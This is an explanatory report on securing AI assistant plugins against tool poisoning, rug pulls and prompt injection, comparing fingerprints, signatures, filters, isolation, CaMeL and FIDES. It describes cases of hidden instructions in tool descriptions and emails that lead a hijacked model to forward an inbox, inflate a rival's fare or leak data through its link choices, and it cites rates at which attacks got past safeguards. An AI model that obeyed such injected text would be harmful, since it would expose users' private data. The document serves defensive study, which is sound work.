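A platform can store a hash, or fingerprint, of each approved tool description and hold back any version that doesn't match until somebody has checked it. This takes almost no computing time, and it would have detected the change when the Deadbugz server replaced its descriptions after three calls.

The fingerprint has to cover everything the model reads, including the names of the input fields. In *MCP Tools*, Beretta, Carlock and Pease of the security company Elastic explain that a suggestive field name alone can make a model fill the field with details of the user's files and settings. The comparison also has to ignore differences that don't matter. When Bharti compared stored hashes with current registry descriptions, 34 of the first 781 mismatches were false, because one program had removed stray spaces before hashing and the other hadn't.

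A fingerprint shows that a text has changed, but not whether the change is harmful. Asking the user to approve every change would soon become a nuisance. At the rate PromptArmor measured in 2026, a user with ten average plugins would have to approve a new description about every nine days, and nearly all of the changes would be harmless. OpenAI's daily scans send changes to automated checks instead.

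A digital signature adds proof of who wrote the text. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose an extension to MCP that works as follows:

1. The developer creates two linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other.
2. They use the secret key to sign each tool's name, description, data formats, version number and permissions.
3. The assistant's software checks the signature with the public key and shows the user the permissions.
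4. After approval, it stores the version number and a hash of the definition.
5. If either changes, it asks the user again.

An impostor could copy the text of Postmark's plugin but couldn't produce Postmark's signature without stealing its secret key. This check works only if someone has established which public key belongs to Postmark. Signatures also don't protect against a dishonest developer, who can sign a hostile description.

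Bhatt and colleagues illustrate the rug pull with a wallpaper tool whose developer secretly changes the server code so that the tool also uploads the user's financial files. Their system would detect this if the change altered the tool's definition or the published format of its requests and responses, but it would miss a change to the code alone because the signature would remain valid. The proposal includes example software but no measurements of the attacks it stops or the delay it adds. Bhatt and colleagues also list other drawbacks, including key management, repeated approvals and the need for many companies to adopt the system.

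A platform can also have a model check the descriptions for hostile instructions. Beretta and colleagues tried this with a short prompt. The model flagged the three poisoned tools for which they report results and passed a harmless calculator. The researchers call the method a demonstration that isn't ready for production, and a handful of examples they wrote themselves is weak evidence of its accuracy. The checking model also has to read the hostile text, so a carefully written description might mislead it too.

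### Requests: what may leave, and where it may go

The simplest way to protect data is to limit what the request asks for and accepts. A field that accepts only a date can't carry a diagnosis, and a weather tool that asks for a city makes the model less likely to send a hospital's address. But the developer then has to anticipate what users need. If a booking tool has no notes field, a guest can't mention a wheelchair unless the developer has added an option for it.

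OpenAI also lets business administrators restrict the values allowed in a field, which it calls parameter constraints. Besides limiting email recipients, OpenAI suggests allowing file sharing only within the company, GitHub requests only to the company's own repositories, and email searches only for messages from approved senders. The last rule keeps strangers' text away from the model, while the others limit where the model can send data. ChatGPT has access to the rules and can explain to the user why a request isn't allowed, but the platform enforces them regardless of what the model outputs.

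These rules stop a hijacked model from emailing an attacker directly. They don't stop it from sending too much data to an approved recipient. A company's own public repository can also still contain text from strangers. The rules block some ordinary work too. For example, an employee can't email a new customer until an administrator adds the customer's domain.

*Casper* (Chong, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes a browser extension that can also remove personal details before they leave the user's device. It first applies fixed rules for things like email addresses, then uses a small model to find names, places and organisations. Finally, a language model running in the browser looks for sensitive topics and warns the user. The extension can recognise a question about morning sickness in "the 10th week" as medical, although the question contains no medical term. On 4,000 invented prompts,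 it detected personal identifiers with 98.5% accuracy and sensitive topics with 89.9%.

Casper checks what the user types. It can't check details that the model later takes from its memory or from another plugin's response, because those are already on the platform. A filter that examines outgoing requests could catch them, but it would have to identify the details the task needs, such as the guest's name for a restaurant booking, and let them through.

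Administrators can also limit where data goes. For some plugins, including Gmail, Slack and GitHub, OpenAI lets them restrict outside calls to approved domains. Data can still leak through the channels that remain open. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a system that permits email, where a hijacked model can send out private data in a plausible message. ZombieAgent leaked data through its choice of links, all of which complied with OpenAI's rule.

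### How often to ask the user

A confirmation prompt lets the user catch mistakes that no rule anticipates. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy*, a guide for developers, recommends prompts for destructive actions. Depending on the workspace, administrators can have ChatGPT ask for confirmation before every read and write, before writes only, or only before important or sensitive actions. They can also allow broader use without routine prompts.

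Asking users for approval more often isn't necessarily safer. If one prompt in 10,000 concerns an attack, a user who answers 20 prompts a day would see an attack once every 500 days on average. Beretta and colleagues write that users now approve tool calls wholesale, but they give no figures. Prompts should work better if they are rare and show the details the user most needs to check, such as the recipient or the amount.

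### Responses: filters and sandboxes

Moderation classifiers check a response for banned content, while prompt injection classifiers check for text meant to direct the model. Both typically score the text and flag it if the score exceeds a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. This could include a security company's newsletter that quotes a prompt injection as a warning, or a recipe, which consists almost entirely of instructions.

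Some defences don't have to label the text as hostile. One is a sanitiser, a program that cleans up each response before the main model reads it. Another repeats the user's request after each response to remind the model of its task. *CapLite* (2026) tested this reminder on eight small models, and 969 of 7,432 attacks (13%) still succeeded. Without any attack, the models completed 47.6% of their tasks. Larger models would probably resist more attacks and complete more tasks.

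A good score on a fixed set of attacks can also mislead, because a real attacker can keep trying and learn from failures. Trail of Bits got past the three scanners that later failed to flag a fake Claude Code plugin, and more than half of the attacks on Claude Opus 4.6's graphical interface got past its additional safeguards by the 200th attempt. Neither test covered filters on plugin responses.

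The sandbox around a plugin's interface prevents a widget from copying the chat the way a browser extension can, but it doesn't stop the widget from displaying a false price or a misleading button. It also creates extra work for developers, who have to declare the addresses they need and wait for approval of some of them.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a platform checks 1,000,000 plugin responses, of which 100 are hostile. Its filter catches 95% of the hostile responses and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. These figures are invented.

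| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

The filter raises 10,094 alarms, and only 95 of them (0.94%) are real. In general, the share of alarms that are real is *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*), where *b* is the share of responses that are hostile, *c* is the share of hostile responses that the filter catches, and *f* is the share of harmless responses that it flags. When *b* is very small, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on *f*. For half of the alarms in this example to be real, the filter would have to flag only about one in 10,500 harmless responses.

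The same calculation helps explain why more than half of the findings checked by hand in Kraishan's registry study were real, since ordinary programming weaknesses are far more common than attacks.

If the platform blocked every flagged response, about 1% of all plugin calls would fail unnecessarily. In the forum thread *ChatGPT App MCP tool calls blocked by OpenAI safety checks before reaching MCP server*, a developer describes what looks like a similar failure, but with a request instead of a response. ChatGPT blocked a search for one-way trips from Frankfurt and Düsseldorf to Ibiza and Mallorca before it reached the developer's server, even though the tool could only read data.

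At two minutes per alarm, human review of the 10,094 alarms would take about 336 hours, and the reviewers would read thousands of innocent users' data. A second filter would help if its errors were independent of the first one's. If it were equally accurate and an alarm were raised only when both filters agreed, there would be about 190 alarms, of which 90 would be real. But missed attacks would rise from 5 to about 10, and two filters trained on similar examples will often make the same mistakes.

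A platform can also respond to an alarm without blocking anything. For instance, it could let the model read the flagged response but require the user's confirmation before any data leaves the conversation. A false alarm would then add one question for the user, and only if the task involved sending data.

### Keeping plugins apart

Other designs are meant to limit what hostile text can do once it gets past the filters. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) gives each plugin its own copy of the model with its own memory. A central program, the hub, receives the user's request and passes it to the right plugin. If one plugin needs another, its request goes through the hub in a fixed format, and the user has to permit it.

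They compared IsolateGPT with an ordinary system in which all plugins share one context. In one test, a ride-hailing plugin's instructions told the model to add $10 to a rival's fare. The model in the ordinary system did so, while IsolateGPT reported the true fares. In another test, a user told a medical plugin about recent heart surgery and later booked a flight. The ordinary system passed the health details to the travel plugin. IsolateGPT asked for permission first, and when the user refused, the travel plugin had to ask for the missing details itself.

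In a larger test with 1,598 attacks, 20.2% succeeded against the ordinary system. With IsolateGPT, 7.6% led to a permission prompt, always with a warning that the request might be malicious. Whether those attacks would succeed depends on how users respond, which the researchers did not test.

IsolateGPT's extra steps added less than 30% to the response time for about three-quarters of the queries, but tasks that used several plugins took 65 seconds on average instead of 30. On a sample of queries, IsolateGPT also cost 1.85 times as much to run. The tests used an early version of GPT-4 and an unoptimised prototype, so the relative figures are more informative than the times in seconds.

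*ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) later identified three ways to attack IsolateGPT. Malicious responses could interrupt a task or take over the component that carries out the plan, and malicious descriptions could manipulate the plan. IsolateGPT was designed on the assumption that the descriptions were trustworthy.

In one design, a model first writes a plan using only the user's request, before it sees any plugin's text. The system then matches each step to an installed plugin, checks that the plan doesn't send private data to the wrong place, and carries it out. No model reads the plugins' responses while the plan is carried out, so a hostile response can't change the plan. In 1,054 test cases, no response got the system to run an attacker's tool. With the best pair of models, the system completed 75.2% of the tasks, failing mostly when it matched a step to the wrong plugin or called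 the plugin incorrectly.

This protection makes the assistant less flexible. An assistant that can't read responses can't summarise an email or change its plan when a restaurant is full. The protection also doesn't stop a hostile plugin that fits the user's request from returning false data.

### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets a model read untrusted text but doesn't let that model call tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how it works. Suppose a user asks the assistant to book the restaurant that Ana recommends in her email. A privileged model sees only this request and writes a short program: fetch Ana's email, find the restaurant's name, book a table. A second, quarantined model, which can't call tools, reads the email and returns the name.

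Ordinary software runs the program and tags each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a rule allows or denies the call based on those tags. A hostile instruction in the email could make the quarantined model return the wrong restaurant, but it could not add a step that forwards the inbox to a stranger, because the program was complete before any model read the email.

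According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test with simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, and completes a similar share of the tasks. But it uses more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the median AgentDojo task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as with no defence. A sanitiser gave similar or better security in that test with much less input text than CaMeL, but nearly as much output. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL much slower than defences based on prompts or filters.

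CaMeL also needs the exact format of each response in advance, because the privileged model writes its program before any response arrives. Many tool descriptions don't include the format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) treats writing the missing documentation as modest, one-time work. That is reasonable for a fixed set of tools, but in a public directory somebody would have to update the documentation whenever a developer changed a format.

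FIDES, a similar design from Microsoft, has more detailed published results. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how FIDES labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. When the assistant combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who may read both pieces may read the result. For example, if Ana and Ben may read one document and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

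Two rules then govern the tools. The assistant may take an important action only if untrusted data did not influence the decision. It may send data only if the set of recipients *R* falls within the set of permitted readers *S* (*R* ⊆ *S*). A platform can relax the first rule for part of a request, for instance by letting untrusted text fill the body of a message but not determine its recipient.

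These rules would block much of what an ordinary assistant does, because everything that follows a single stranger's email counts as untrusted. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text from the main model and shows it only a placeholder. If the next step depends on the text, a separate model can answer a narrow question about it, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. The question is kept narrow because a yes-or-no answer leaves an attacker little room to give instructions.

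Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without the rules, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary assistant and 21 against FIDES. No attacks succeeded against either when the rules were applied. The table shows the share of tasks each completed when there was no attack.

| Type of task | Ordinary assistant, no rules | Ordinary assistant with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
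| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

So the rules provided the complete protection, and FIDES recovered some of the usefulness they took away. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES's average advantage over the ordinary assistant with rules grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Newer models would probably use the placeholders even better. But some tasks failed because the rules worked as intended. Many banking tasks, for example, ask the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent.

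The finding that no attacks succeeded also has limits. Costa and colleagues used one fixed style of attack. This matters less than it would for a filter, because the rules don't depend on how the text is worded. But the rules do depend on correct labels, and they marked as untrusted every type of field that the benchmark's attacks used. The operator of a real platform doesn't know in advance where an attack will appear. The operator could mark everything from outside plugins as untrusted, but the rules would then block more legitimate tasks.

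FIDES also assumes tool descriptions are trustworthy, so it doesn't cover tool poisoning. It doesn't stop an email from corrupting its own summary, for instance by getting the quarantined model to leave everything out. Its rules cover data the assistant sends directly, but not what an observer can infer from which tools the assistant calls and in what order. ZombieAgent exploited this kind of leak. Costa and colleagues chose not to block such leaks because doing so would rule out too many ordinary tasks.

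### Watching what a plugin does

Behavioural monitoring can reveal some misconduct that doesn't show up in a plugin's text. One method is to connect the plugin to test accounts, each belonging to an invented person with an email address that appears nowhere else. If an advertisement arrives at an address that only a restaurant plugin received, the address probably came from that plugin or from a service it used.

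Test accounts can reveal misuse only if the server can't recognise them. Suppose a hostile server misuses the data of a random 1% of its users. With 100 test accounts, the chance that at least one is affected is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 300 accounts it is about 95%. But the platform learns of the misuse only if somebody uses the data in a visible way, so a server that stored everything and didn't use it for a year would go undetected during that year.

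Another method compares what a plugin should do with what it does. A tester can send a message through an email plugin and then check the list of recipients in the email service's own log. For postmark-mcp, the request would have shown one recipient and the log two. Testers can also check whether a tool labelled "read-only" changes anything in a test account. They can also repeat the same call many times, which would have exposed the change in Deadbugz. A mismatch may come from a bug or an outdated label, so it doesn't prove an attack.

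Once a problem is known, logs help to establish what happened. OpenAI aims to make at least 99% of the entries in its compliance logs available within 30 minutes and keeps the log files for 30 days. A company that discovers a hostile plugin after two months therefore needs its own copies to find out whose data the plugin received. OpenAI also says it monitors plugins for unusual activity, but it doesn't explain how or publish the results.

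Once the evidence against a plugin is strong enough, the platform can disable it for everyone. It should act quickly because each further request may expose more data, but a mistaken shutdown interrupts every user of a legitimate service. Switching off only the suspicious tool, or only its ability to change data, makes a mistake less disruptive.

### Does inspection give the platform more user data?

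These checks require the platform to look through users' email, files and bookings, which may itself be a privacy problem. Chong and colleagues raise this objection to provider-side filters, arguing that a provider may have reasons to keep sensitive data and that users can't see what its filter does.

The objection is weaker for requests and responses that pass through the model. The platform already has this text, so a filter that immediately discards its result reveals nothing new. Users would be exposed further if the platform then stored flagged text for longer, showed it to reviewers or used it to train better filters. With a 1% false alarm rate, most of the text affected would be harmless.

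Some traffic doesn't pass through the model, such as pictures that a widget loads from its developer's server, or the files that Anthropic plans to let users send directly to plugins. Inspecting this traffic would give the platform data it might not otherwise see, so the objection to inspection is much stronger here.

Several checks need little user data. Fingerprints use the developer's text, test accounts belong to invented people, and source tags can record that a name came from an email without storing the name. Content filters and detailed logs need the most user data, so strict limits on storage and access matter most for them.

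### One call through a combination of checks

In the earlier example, the user wants to book the restaurant that Ana recommended, for four people on Friday at eight, and has connected an email plugin and a restaurant plugin. The platform first compares both plugins' descriptions with the approved fingerprints. The restaurant plugin has added a tool for ordering taxis, so the platform leaves that tool out until somebody has checked it.

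One model plans the steps, using only the user's request and the approved descriptions. The email search can return only messages from Ana. Her latest message includes a forwarded advertisement with a hidden instruction to send the user's inbox to a stranger. Even if a filter misses the instruction, the quarantined model that reads the message has no tools, and the plan contains no step for sending mail. At worst, the quarantined model returns the wrong restaurant name, which the platform tags as untrusted.

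The request to the restaurant plugin contains the restaurant's name, the date, the time and the number of guests. It has no free-text field, so the plugin doesn't receive Ana's message. The response lists the available tables, and a sandboxed widget shows a seating plan.

Because the restaurant's name came from an email, the platform shows it to the user with the date and time and asks them to confirm the booking. The user may then notice that Ana recommended somewhere else. After the user agrees, the platform sends the guest's name and the booking goes through. The platform logs the tools, the time and the source tags.

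The plugin server now has the guest's name, which it needs to hold the table. If the developer also uses the name for marketing, the platform may find out only weeks later, when an advertisement reaches one of its test accounts.
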